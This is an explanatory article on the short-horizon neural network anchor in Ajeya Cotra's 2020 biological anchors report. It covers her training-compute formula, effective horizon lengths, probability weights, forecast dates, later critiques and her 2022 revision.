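# The short-horizon neural network anchor in Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report

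## The 2020 report and its formula for training compute

The short-horizon neural network anchor is one of six hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set them out in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Under the short-horizon hypothesis, a neural network of roughly brain scale is large enough for transformative AI and can learn from feedback that arrives within seconds or minutes. Cotra did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020. OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in June 2020, near the end of that period. She posted the draft on the forum LessWrong on September 18, 2020. In her covering note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and that the conclusions were not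 yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

Open Philanthropy uses the term transformative AI (TAI) for software that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Cotra quantified this as making the world economy grow about ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. She told Daniel Filan in the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that the definition deliberately leaves open what the software looks like and whether it is one program or many. Her employer mainly wanted to know whether there was a believable case for TAI within 10 to 20 years, which would justify spending more on AI risk and making more specific bets on which institutions and methods would matter.

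Cotra narrowed the question to one she could estimate. She imagined a single trained model that would transform the economy if people ran many copies of it, and asked in which year an AI project could afford the computation to train it. She used that year as a proxy for the arrival of TAI. TAI could arrive earlier if several specialised models together transform the economy before anyone trains one that could do so alone, or later if developers can afford the computation but lack the right data or training environments.

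In the 1990s, Ray Kurzweil and others had already used estimates of the brain's computing power to forecast human-level AI. They followed the falling price of hardware and expected human-level AI once a machine as powerful as the brain cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. Such forecasts usually fell between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought these dates were too early, because having a computer that could run a brain-like program doesn't mean having the program. She added an estimate of the cost of finding the program, which for a neural network means the cost of training.

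### Units and anchors

Cotra counts computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP, while the speed of a machine or a brain is a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Because the totals are so large, they are easier to write in the form 1e16, meaning a 1 followed by 16 zeros, and to compare in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten.

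A model's subjective second is the running time that corresponds to one second of human thought. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, quotes Cotra's example of a language model. People read about three or four words per second, so the model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. A model that runs on 1,000 times as many FLOP/s as the brain but also processes words 1,000 times as fast as a person uses the same number of FLOP per subjective second as the brain.

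An anchor is a biological quantity used as the starting point for a compute estimate. The table lists the six anchors in order of the training compute they imply. Each median is Cotra's estimate of the compute it would take to train TAI with only the algorithms and network designs of 2020.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to about age 32 | 1e28 |
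| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-scale model, feedback within seconds or minutes | 1e31 |
| Genome | Brain-scale processing, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3e33 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain-scale model, feedback within hours or days | 3e34 |
| Long-horizon neural network | Brain-scale model, feedback within months or years | 1e38 |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 |

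The lifetime and evolution anchors are direct counts of computation. For a lifetime, 1e15 FLOP/s over a billion seconds is 1e24 FLOP. Cotra raised this by three orders of magnitude because human designs usually cost far more to make than their natural counterparts. She then raised it a little further because companies could already afford the cheapest part of the range and had not produced TAI. For evolution, she multiplied about 1e16 seconds by 1e25 FLOP/s, her guess at the combined computation of ancestral populations at any one time.

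For the other four anchors, Cotra used the brain to estimate how much processing the finished model needs, then estimated training compute from trends in machine learning. These anchors don't count computation that nature has already performed. She spread 90% of her probability over the six anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are too low.

### Effective horizon length

The three neural network anchors differ in their effective horizon length, which is how much subjective time a model must run, on average, before one data point shows whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Training consists of a great many such changes, so the compute needed to judge each one greatly affects the total.

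Predicting the next word is close to the shortest case, because the model's guess can be checked against the true word within about a subjective second. A model meant to master an unfamiliar profession over several months, as a person can, takes much longer to evaluate. To find out which of two nearly identical versions learns better, researchers may have to run both through months of subjective experience for a single data point. The interview with Filan gives cases in between, such as a ten-minute game of StarCraft that ends in a win or a loss, or an hour spent on a hard mathematics problem before checking the answer at the back of the book.

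Cotra distinguished the horizon from noise. If an image classifier learns whether it was right only one time in ten, it needs more images, but it can process them in parallel because no guess depends on the one before. Making a pot of coffee has a clear outcome, but it comes only after a series of steps that must be done in order. Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones, but not that horizons would stay as short, because they had already been growing. The Atari-playing systems of 2015 were set to optimize over roughly the next seven seconds of play, and by 2020 the figure for systems playing StarCraft and Dota was five to ten minutes.

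### The formula

For the neural network anchors, the estimate is a product:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per data point. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed to set them. The units cancel to leave a total in FLOP. Doubling H doubles the training compute. Only H changes between the three neural network anchors, while F, P, K and α keep the same central values. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and considered anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

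**F** is the computation per subjective second. Cotra started from a study of the brain by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. The central figure, 1e15 FLOP/s, rests on an argument about synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing does the work of perhaps one to ten FLOP. Neurons could also be doing complicated things internally, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each neuron would have to do more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to dominate the total. Carlsmith went through many of the other places where critics usually suggest the brain does a good deal of computation and found most of them not very plausible, though the estimate remains uncertain by a couple of orders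 of magnitude.

Cotra then raised the figure tenfold, to 1e16, as the net result of two adjustments. A transformative model need not do everything a brain does, which might lower the figure by one order of magnitude. But human designs tend to be worse than evolved ones. Cameras have fewer effective pixels than eyes and cost more to make, and solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but are much more expensive to manufacture. She put this handicap at about two orders of magnitude for the network designs of 2020. Her estimate is a judgement from analogy, and nobody has measured the ratio for brains and neural networks.

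**P, the number of parameters.** In most network designs, each parameter takes part in roughly 1 to 100 FLOP every time the network processes an input, a step called a forward pass. Cotra estimated that a transformative model running at human speed would need between 0.1 and 10 forward passes per second, and she checked this range in three ways:

- Synapses fire about 0.1 to 2 times per second, so if parameters are like synapses, the model should use each one about that often.
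- People speak about 2.5 words per second and read about 4, which for a language model with one word or word-piece per pass means a few passes per second.
- Human reaction times run from 250 milliseconds down to about 100 for fighter pilots and top video-game players, which means 4 to 10 passes per second.

Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with an F of 1e16 would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra favoured the lower part of that range, because a model with fewer parameters needs less data and developers would try to economise. For simplicity, she used the whole distribution for F shifted down by 1.5 OOM, a factor of about 30, which puts the centre at 3e14 parameters. That is slightly below the number of synapses in the brain and well over a thousand times GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

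The ratio is only a pattern among familiar designs, and some systems depart from it. Deep Blue, the chess computer, did an enormous amount of calculation with few learned parameters, while Google's GShard, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only a small fraction of its parameters on any one pass.

Because P is calculated from F, any error in the brain estimate enters the formula twice. If F is ten times too low, P is also ten times too low, and the training estimate is about 60 times too low.

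Cotra set K at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8, the two constants that determine how much data a model needs. She weighed theoretical arguments alongside measurements, mainly the 2020 scaling laws of Jared Kaplan and colleagues, which describe how a language model's performance changes with its size, data and training compute. (The 2022 Chinchilla scaling law implies a need for more data.) With α at 0.8, a model ten times larger needs about six times as many data points. A model with 3e14 parameters needs about 6.5e14 data points, or a little over two per parameter.

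This part of the formula extrapolates furthest beyond the evidence, since nobody in 2020 had trained an ordinary network within three orders of magnitude of that size. Over that range, a small error in the exponent greatly changes the data requirement. With K held fixed, an α of 0.9 would multiply it by 28.

Cotra also applied the formula to a smaller case, estimating the cost of training a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She supposed that learning a game takes about an hour, so H is 3,600 subjective seconds. She chose a model between a bee and a mouse, with an F of 1e11 and 3e9 parameters. The formula gives about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at her 2020 price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar. (The printed calculation has 1e11 in place of the parameter count, but the answer fits 3e9.) She thought it was no surprise, at that price, that nobody had trained such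 a model.

### From compute to a date

To convert her estimates from FLOP into years, Cotra forecast how much compute developers could afford. She projected three trends forward from 2025. In Epoch AI's summary of her assumptions, the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, until hardware is around a million times cheaper. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest national economy, which she justified by citing past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, down to a floor that differs from anchor to anchor. Spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar gives the largest affordable training run in each year, and TAI becomes affordable once that run is as large as the compute requirement for that year. Cotra did this for the whole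 weighted spread of estimates, which covers some 22 orders of magnitude, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

Of the three trends, algorithmic progress had the least support. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main component of the model, in a passage of the report quoted in the Astral Codex Ten essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match the best network of 2012. The requirement fell 44-fold, halving roughly every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, with a halving every two to three years.

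## The short-horizon hypothesis as stated in 2020

Under the short-horizon hypothesis, the effective horizon length H lies between 1 and 1,000 subjective seconds. Cotra's distribution over this range is log-uniform, with a one-third probability each for 1 to 10 seconds, 10 to 100 seconds and 100 to 1,000 seconds. The median is about 32 seconds. Describing the horizon as "seconds" is therefore shorthand, since the range extends to almost 17 minutes.

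Cotra set the lower end at one second because the shortest-horizon problems of 2020, such as predicting the next word, were close to it. The upper end, 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), comes from dividing the whole range, from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years), into three parts that each cover a factor of 1,000. She called this division somewhat arbitrary. A model that needs 20 subjective minutes per data point counts as medium-horizon, although nothing about training changes at 17 minutes.

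### The compute estimate

Putting a horizon of 32 seconds into the formula, with central values for everything else, gives:

1e16 × 32 × 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 ≈ 2e32 FLOP

With a horizon of one second the total would be 6.5e30 FLOP, and with 1,000 seconds it would be 6.5e33.

The published medians are lower than 2e32 and differ from each other. Cotra gives about 1e31, while Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, a visual summary of the report, gives about 1e32. Most of this difference looks like rounding. Rohin Shah, who summarised the draft in a comment under Cotra's LessWrong post, noted that Cotra's distributions centre on H × 1e30 FLOP. At H = 32 seconds, that is about 3e31, which is halfway between 1e31 and 1e32 on a logarithmic scale. The long-horizon figures differ in the same way: Shah's rule gives 3e37, the report 1e38 and the summary 1e37. For the medium horizon, the rule and both documents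 give 3e34. A median of 3e31 also fits Cotra's forecast for 2100, in which better algorithms have cut the short-horizon requirement about a hundredfold, to 3e29.

Rounding doesn't explain the remaining gap, a factor of six or seven between 3e31 and the worked sum. Shah had found a gap in the other direction when he multiplied medians by hand, with 1e13 data points instead of 6.5e14, and got only H × 1e29. He suspected that his figure differed from Cotra's because she combined whole probability distributions, whose combined median need not equal the product of the separate medians. This could also explain why the worked sum differs, but the report doesn't establish this. At the growth rates Cotra assumed, a factor of seven in compute corresponds to a little over two years.

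### Reasons to expect a short horizon

Cotra thought that networks trained with short horizons, using techniques much like those of 2020, could probably automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the economically valuable work that people do. In one of her examples, customer service, developers would train a language model on text from the internet, then on transcripts of recorded calls, then connect it to live calls and keep improving it with ratings from customers or supervisors. The horizon would be at most the length of a call. She guessed that it would be much shorter, because much of the training goes into producing sensible English, and the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said. She thought code completion, scheduling, copy-editing and repetitive factory work were similar, since all divide into short pieces for which developers can define a training task.

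Automating 5% of work would not make the economy grow ten times faster. For the hypothesis to hold, short-horizon training must also somehow produce the ability to do tasks that take months, and Cotra described several ways this could happen.

Learning to predict might account for nearly all the computation used in training. If a model learns useful concepts while being trained to predict what comes next in text or video, it may need very little further training to reach human level at other skills, including those used on tasks that take a long time. Several researchers told Cotra they found this plausible, and she cited their view in explaining the weight she gave the hypothesis.

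Human judgement could also replace distant results as the source of feedback. Small children mostly seek the immediate approval of adults, but adults approve of homework and tooth-brushing, whose benefits come much later. Developers could similarly reward a model for steps that experts expect to turn out well, or train it to imitate the experts. This might not take much human time. If recognising good behaviour is easier than producing it, a small network can learn to predict people's ratings from a modest number of examples, and developers can then use it to give the large model feedback as often as they like.

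Long reasoning might be built from short steps. Someone deciding whether to sell a company works through a chain of considerations and could explain each one. Developers could train a model on the individual steps, run it many times to reach a careful decision, and then train it to give that decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in a similar way. It searched many moves ahead, and training then adjusted the network to match what the search found.

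Some behaviour learned over short periods may also carry over to longer ones. Cotra expected that a large enough model trained on sums of increasing length would eventually solve much longer sums, because learning the rules of arithmetic is the most natural way to do well on all of them.

Her last main argument is that long-range skills may need few examples. She imagined a simulated creature that must learn to control a complicated body, which is hard but gives quick feedback. It earns a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 timesteps. Finding out which way to go has a horizon of 10,000, but the answer, "keep going left", is very simple. If learning to move takes N data points and learning the direction takes M, the average horizon is:

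(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

If one data point in a hundred concerns direction, the average is about 100 timesteps. If one in 100,000 does, the average is 1.1. The argument therefore works only if a very small share of the data points concern long-range direction.

Cotra's real example is OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2. A game typically lasts about 20 minutes, but the system became strong with a horizon of only about two minutes, which is shorter than the five to ten minutes she gave elsewhere for systems of this kind. It was so good at fast combat that it needed only mediocre overall strategy to beat people. Cotra was cautious about the comparison because nobody could tell how much of the network's capacity went into each skill. Dota also rewards reflexes more than most jobs do, so the example is better evidence about games than about research or management.

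Cotra noted two more ways to shorten the horizon. First, some valuable work consists of self-contained tasks, such as a venture capitalist's decisions about new companies or individual cases in law and medicine, so a model could do it with feedback every few hours or days. That supports the medium-horizon hypothesis more than the short one. Second, when a decision takes years to have its effects, the model may need to act only at the start. Developers would then have to simulate only its surroundings, which she expected to take less computation. She thought researchers would need time to develop the infrastructure and know-how for all these methods, so a horizon of a few minutes was more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. Her model doesn't include this change over time.

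### Reasons to expect a longer one

The case against short horizons starts from what a transformative model would have to do. To raise economic growth tenfold on its own, it would have to replace people in a wide range of jobs, or speed up research so much that other transformative technologies followed within a couple of years. Cotra thought that to do either, the model would need to learn skills and ideas not fully represented in its training data, about as efficiently as a person does.

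Training a neural network is far less efficient than that. Professional players of StarCraft and Dota practise for a few years, whereas DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft for 400,000 subjective years and OpenAI Five played Dota for 7,000. GPT-3 processed the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading but was still much less useful than a person in nearly all language-based jobs. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, applies one simple rule to every data point, while people can reason about what a new piece of information implies. Researchers had used the method for decades without making it dramatically more efficient. Cotra therefore expected them to need meta-learning, in which ordinary training produces a model that learns in its own, better way.

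Cotra took evolution as a guide to how long it takes to judge such a model. Dogs learn to herd sheep or guide the blind over months of training. Natural selection developed this kind of learning ability over hundreds of millions of generations, each probably lasting several months or years. She used the length of a generation as her starting point for the meta-learning horizon. This is a separate question from whether training would require as much computation as evolution did, which she thought much less likely.

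Generation length is weak evidence, and Cotra called it a "naive" default that could be much too high. Natural selection works through survival and reproduction, so it is slow even for traits such as eyesight that an engineer can test in seconds. The record of AI systems in 2020 is better evidence. In Cotra's view, no system had convincingly shown the kind of learning that takes a person several minutes, such as picking up a new video game. GPT-3 could do new tasks after seeing a few examples, but these were mostly tasks that people could understand from a description and finish in under a minute. These limits could mean that meta-learning needs longer horizons or that the models were too small, and Cotra expected that both were part of the explanation.

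### When a task mixes several horizons

A StarCraft player uses reflexes all the time, tactics several times a game and strategy over the whole game. A transformative model would also have to learn skills on different timescales, so its effective horizon is an average, and a few very long data points can dominate that average. If 1% of the data points each take a subjective year, the average is at least three and a half days, which is well into the medium range. The average can stay below 1,000 seconds only if no more than about one data point in 30,000 takes a year.

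Cotra explored this with a model in which longer timescales get less data. A fraction q of the data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of the remaining data goes to the next timescale, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is about 4.4 subjective years when q = 0.2 and 15 minutes when q = 0.8.

Both results follow if each timescale is ten times the one before and the last one receives all the remaining data. At q = 0.8, only about one data point in two million has the longest horizon, but they account for more than half of the 15-minute average. The same arithmetic gives 25 days at q = 0.5 and nine seconds at q = 0.9. An average of 32 seconds, the short-horizon median, requires a q of about 0.87. So in this model, the hypothesis holds only if skills transfer very well from each timescale to the next. Nobody had measured q, and Cotra offered the model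 mainly to show how sensitive the answer is to q.

Cotra began her research thinking that long-horizon training would probably account for most of the cost, but ended it very uncertain. Differing intuitions on this question seemed to her an important reason the people she spoke to disagreed about when TAI would arrive.

### The 20% weight

Each weight is Cotra's probability that a given hypothesis describes the minimum computation needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods.

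| Hypothesis | Weight | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | Models need far more examples than people do, and companies could already afford part of the range |
| Short-horizon neural network | 20% | Prediction may dominate the cost, or shortcuts may replace slow feedback |
| Genome | 10% | A possible guide to how much long-horizon data is necessary |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 30% | Shortcuts may reduce a horizon of months to hours or days |
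| Long-horizon neural network | 15% | The default if no shortcut works |
| Evolution | 10% | Allows for much larger models or much less efficient training |
| None of these | 10% | All six estimates may be too low |

Cotra started with the anchors that require the most compute. She put about 90% on the evolution anchor's compute or less being enough, and 80% on the long-horizon anchor's compute or less. She then divided the 80% according to how plausible she found shortcuts that would reduce the compute needed. If meta-learning has a natural horizon of several months, it must be shortened by a factor of 100 to 1,000 to reach hours or days. Reaching seconds or minutes takes a factor of 100,000 to a million, which is why she gave the medium horizon more weight than the short one. Epoch AI gives 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, but the report and Cotra's replies on LessWrong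 give 20% for the short horizon and 15% for the long one.

In her replies, she also wrote that someone who thinks a larger GPT-3 would be transformative should put most of their weight on the short horizon and perhaps narrow its range to 0.1–30 seconds. The 20% includes some weight for this view, which she found plausible but not likely because she expected TAI to need a longer horizon than GPT-3's and had seen no clear evidence otherwise. She gave the short horizon slightly more weight because her formula assumes that training data grows in proportion to the horizon, which might be wrong. In her aggressive set of inputs, the short-horizon and lifetime anchors together get 50%, compared with 25% in her best guess.

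Shah gave the short horizon 30%, the medium 40% and the long 10%. He argued that developers could train a model directly on research instead of waiting for meta-learning. Even if a scientist needed a full working year to produce one data point, which Shah considered a large overestimate, the horizon would be 2,000 hours, or about 7 million seconds, near the bottom of the long-horizon range.

The weight also reflects a correction for what companies could already afford. AlphaStar, the most expensive training run in a published paper, used about 1e23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. If that much computation, or even a few orders of magnitude more, were enough for TAI, Cotra would have expected some company to have trained it already. She therefore assigned zero probability to requirements below 1e23 FLOP, left the probabilities above 1e27 FLOP unchanged, and reduced those in between by less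 and less as the requirement increased. This removed about 10% of the short-horizon distribution, 30% of the lifetime distribution, and less than 5% of any other.

The estimate has a median near 3e31 FLOP but still puts some probability on such low levels because Cotra was very unsure how large the model must be. If the model needs only 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, a ten-thousandth of her central value, the formula gives about 1e25 FLOP at a 32-second horizon. That much compute would have cost little more than $100 million in 2020.

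A commenter on LessWrong objected that Cotra should have treated the high end of the distributions in the same way, because deep learning was already more successful than one would expect if TAI needed fifteen more orders of magnitude of computation. Cotra replied that she had done so by giving less weight to the hypotheses that required more computation. She had removed probability from the distributions themselves only at the low end, where the evidence rules out particular amounts of computation within a hypothesis.

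### Dates under the hypothesis

Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the short-horizon compute requirement every three years, up to a total improvement of about 100-fold. For the medium and long horizons, she assumed a halving every two years, with limits of 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold, because she thought harder problems leave more room for improvement.

A halving time of three years is more than twice the 16 months in her main source on image recognition. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her reasons for the slower rate. Researchers can work directly on lowering the cost of a narrow benchmark, but nobody had trained a transformative model, so the cost of training one could fall only as a by-product of other work. Separate progress might also be needed in areas such as vision, language and motor control. She acknowledged "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust the rate.

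Her central values imply a date of about 2037. In 2020 a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP, and she expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. With the price of computation halving every two and a half years, that would buy 4e26 FLOP. By then, better algorithms would have reduced a requirement of 3e31 FLOP to a little under 1e31, leaving a gap of about 24,000-fold. Growth in spending and improvements in hardware and algorithms together halve the gap 1.23 times a year, which closes it in just under 12 years.

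| Effective horizon | Compute with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Affordable in about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1e30 | 2033 |
| 32 seconds | 3e31 | 2037 |
| 1,000 seconds | 1e33 | 2041 |

These dates assume steady growth, but Cotra's curves level off gradually, which would make the dates somewhat later. Her median for all the hypotheses together was 2052, about fifteen years after the middle date in the table. The range of horizons accounts for only part of the uncertainty, since a value of F ten times higher or lower moves the date by about another five years.

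The hundredfold limit matters as much as the halving time. If algorithms had improved at the 16-month rate from 2020, they would have reached the limit before 2030, and the middle date would have moved only from 2037 to about 2035 or 2036. Without the limit, the middle date would have moved to 2032 or 2033.

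## Criticism, experiments and Cotra's revision, 2020 to 2023

Most early readers accepted Cotra's framework but disagreed about its inputs. Rohin Shah summarised the draft in his AI alignment newsletter and adopted its forecast with a few changes. He gave the short horizon a weight of 30%, compared with Cotra's 20%, which made his forecast earlier. His other changes outweighed this, so his median date was about 2055, slightly later than hers. He thought Cotra's spending forecast was closer to an upper bound. If a whole project costs ten times its final training run, a $1 billion run in 2025 means a $10 billion project, or about 40% of Google's annual research budget at the time. He also expected developers to lose time making the systems aligned, robust and reliable.

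Daniel Kokotajlo argued for more weight on the anchors that require less computation. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he asked what researchers could build with a trillion times as much computation as the largest projects of 2020 used. Scaling up AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP by that factor gives 1e35 FLOP, more than the median for either the short-horizon or the medium-horizon anchor. Kokotajlo regarded even the medium-horizon anchor as a soft upper bound, an amount of computation that would probably be enough by one route or another. His argument moves probability away from the long-horizon and evolution anchors, but it doesn't favour the short-horizon anchor over other routes that need relatively little computation.

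### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imagined dialogues with people who had used biology to forecast AI. One is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 1e13 operations per second. He expected strong AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would match that speed. They reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

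Yudkowsky argued that the date of AI's arrival depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be graphed. He compared Moravec's method to noting that the brain runs on 20 watts and predicting that AI will arrive in the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that the comparison is useless, and he expected the same to be true of computation.

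Cotra had corrected Moravec's most obvious omission by including the computation needed for training, but Yudkowsky thought this didn't help. He denied that anyone would build human-level AI by running ten trillion rounds of gradient descent on a model with 300 trillion parameters, Cotra's central value for P.

The objection applies to the short-horizon anchor's F and P, which are based on the brain, but not to its horizon, which is based on experience with machine learning. Part of the objection suggests that Cotra's F, and therefore her training estimate, is too high. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain must do quick tasks in about 100 sequential steps and compensate by doing a great deal in parallel. A computer can perform billions of steps in sequence, and Yudkowsky was confident that a well-designed mind would need fewer operations than a brain.

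Yudkowsky also predicted that a GPT model scaled up to human size would level off "at not very far beyond the GPT-3 level", which would refute the short-horizon hypothesis if correct. The version of the hypothesis that requires the least compute is a brain-scale language model with a horizon of about one second. The prediction is about how well language models scale, so experiments can test it without settling anything about biology.

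Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He thought something not too far from the GPT architecture was a strong contender for producing TAI, especially with decades more research on methods and training environments. He mainly defended Cotra's report by arguing that it doesn't need to predict how developers will build TAI, because by the time they can afford an approach that would work, someone will probably have used that approach or a cheaper one.

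He had already made this argument in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He expected that by 2060 developers would be able to afford almost any training run they needed, so he would be mildly surprised if TAI had not arrived by then. He put the probability of TAI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036.

This defence works better for anchors that require more compute than for the short-horizon anchor. Enough compute for long-horizon training is also enough for all the less demanding neural network routes. But under Cotra's weights, there was only about a 25% chance that short-horizon compute or less would be enough, so nobody who shared those weights should be surprised if developers could afford that much and TAI had not appeared. Karnofsky accepted that TAI would be hard to achieve by 2036 if long-horizon tasks proved important. He also knew AI researchers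 who thought the report underrated its more aggressive anchors.

In the comments under Karnofsky's reply, one reader objected that data could be as great an obstacle as computation. Developers of language models had been lucky, the reader argued, because people had already written enormous amounts of text suited to next-word prediction. Another commenter replied that a company spending $10 billion on computation could, for a tenth as much, pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to collect data and build training environments. The first reader doubted that money could so easily produce data containing the structure of very difficult tasks. A short horizon reduces the computation needed to process each piece of feedback, but developers still have to find a source of feedback.

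Changing the weights did not always change the forecast much. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of the dispute, Scott Alexander raised the weight on the lifetime anchor from 5% to 20% and left the short-horizon anchor at 20%. He also assumed faster algorithmic progress, slower hardware progress and a spending ceiling of 0.1% of the economy instead of 1%. Together, these changes moved the median from 2052 to about 2065.

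### The Chinchilla result

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind published new measurements of how much data a language model needs. They trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They found that developers make the best use of computation by increasing parameters and data in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation as their earlier model Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters.

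This result changes α in Cotra's formula from 0.8 to 1. K must change too, because she chose it to go with an exponent of 0.8. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, so a simple replacement for her data rule is 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model size (parameters) | Data points under Cotra's rule | Data points at 20 per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 1.75e11 | 1.7e12 | 3.5e12 |
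| Brain scale, 3e14 | 6.5e14 | 6e15 |

The two rules differ by a factor of two at GPT-3's size and by a factor of nine at brain scale. With a 32-second horizon, the worked estimate rises from 2e32 to 2e33 FLOP. At Cotra's assumed growth rates, this increase delays the short-horizon date by about two and a half years. She agreed that Chinchilla was a reason to expect TAI later, since her method starts from a fixed model size.

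Several readers thought the discovery of a more efficient training method should be a reason to expect TAI sooner. Developers can still train models the old way, so the discovery can't increase the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The estimate rises only if TAI requires a model of fixed size trained on the ideal amount of data.

One commenter gave a biological reason to doubt that requirement. A brain can't get more training data without a longer life or faster senses, so evolution may have made it larger than it would need to be with unlimited data. A smaller network trained on more data might then match it. Under the Chinchilla rule, both the computation per data point and the number of data points grow with model size, so training compute grows with its square. If a model a third of brain scale were enough, it would need a ninth of the compute, which would cancel the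 ninefold increase, while a model a tenth of brain scale would need a hundredth.

Another commenter objected that a smaller model might match a person's existing skills but learn new ones more slowly. People become fluent after the equivalent of a few billion tokens, far fewer than language models are trained on. Whether P can fall therefore depends partly on whether TAI must learn as efficiently as a person, which is also the main question about the horizon.

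The Chinchilla rule also makes data scarcity a more serious problem. A 2022 estimate put publicly available text at about 3.2 trillion tokens. A brain-scale model would need nearly 2,000 times as many data points, so it would also have to learn from video, audio, simulations or other sources.

### Cotra's revision of August 2022

Two years after finishing the report, Cotra published new overall probabilities for when TAI would arrive. They combine all the hypotheses with her other evidence.

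| Probability of TAI | Date in 2020 | Date in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | 2064 | 2050 |

Her probability of TAI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. She expected the numbers to remain volatile.

Her most important change was to lower the bar for TAI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. She now thought a model that could automate most machine learning work would be enough. For example, if AI developers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, and AI made them ten times faster, they would need only one year. Automating a single field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and Cotra thought machine learning was especially suited to short-horizon training.

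Programmers have produced a great deal of data for such a model. Developers could use public code, private company code, recordings of engineers' keystrokes and examples generated by smaller models. Cotra noted that much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in its code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experiments behind its results. AI research also has a fairly well-defined set of things to try, such as small changes to network designs and training methods, and a model could test a great many of them without being especially creative.

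This weakened her main reason for expecting a long horizon. In 2020 she had thought that TAI would need meta-learning, which raised her median horizon to several subjective hours. By 2022 she had seen little evidence that meta-learning took less compute than she had supposed, or that ordinary training could match people's efficiency without it. But she now thought the first transformative models could work without human-like learning. Inefficiently trained coding models could speed up AI research first, and AI that learns efficiently would come later.

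One apparent counterexample was language models' ability to pick up a task from a few examples. Cotra still discounted this ability because a person would grasp such a task almost immediately. Another was EfficientZero, a game-playing system that had learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. Cotra replied that it spent much of this time learning facts, such as which way a paddle moves, that she thought a person would grasp in 15 to 60 seconds. She would have been more impressed by a model that trained on many video games and then learned to play an unfamiliar one decently within a few hours.

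She also separated a "GPT-N" anchor from the original short-horizon hypothesis. The new anchor assumes that training TAI takes about as much computation as scaling a language model up to roughly brain size. Its horizon is about one second instead of 32, so it requires roughly 30 times less computation. Cotra now put significant weight on it. She thought the most likely version would also include reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, with this stage needing far less data than the original training.

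Cotra also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated. With her growth rates unchanged, correcting this moves the central short-horizon date from about 2037 to 2034, and the GPT-N date from about 2033 to 2030. Applying the Chinchilla rule at fixed brain scale almost exactly cancels the change. The case for earlier dates under this hypothesis therefore depends more on the one-second horizon and the lower bar for TAI than on cheaper hardware.

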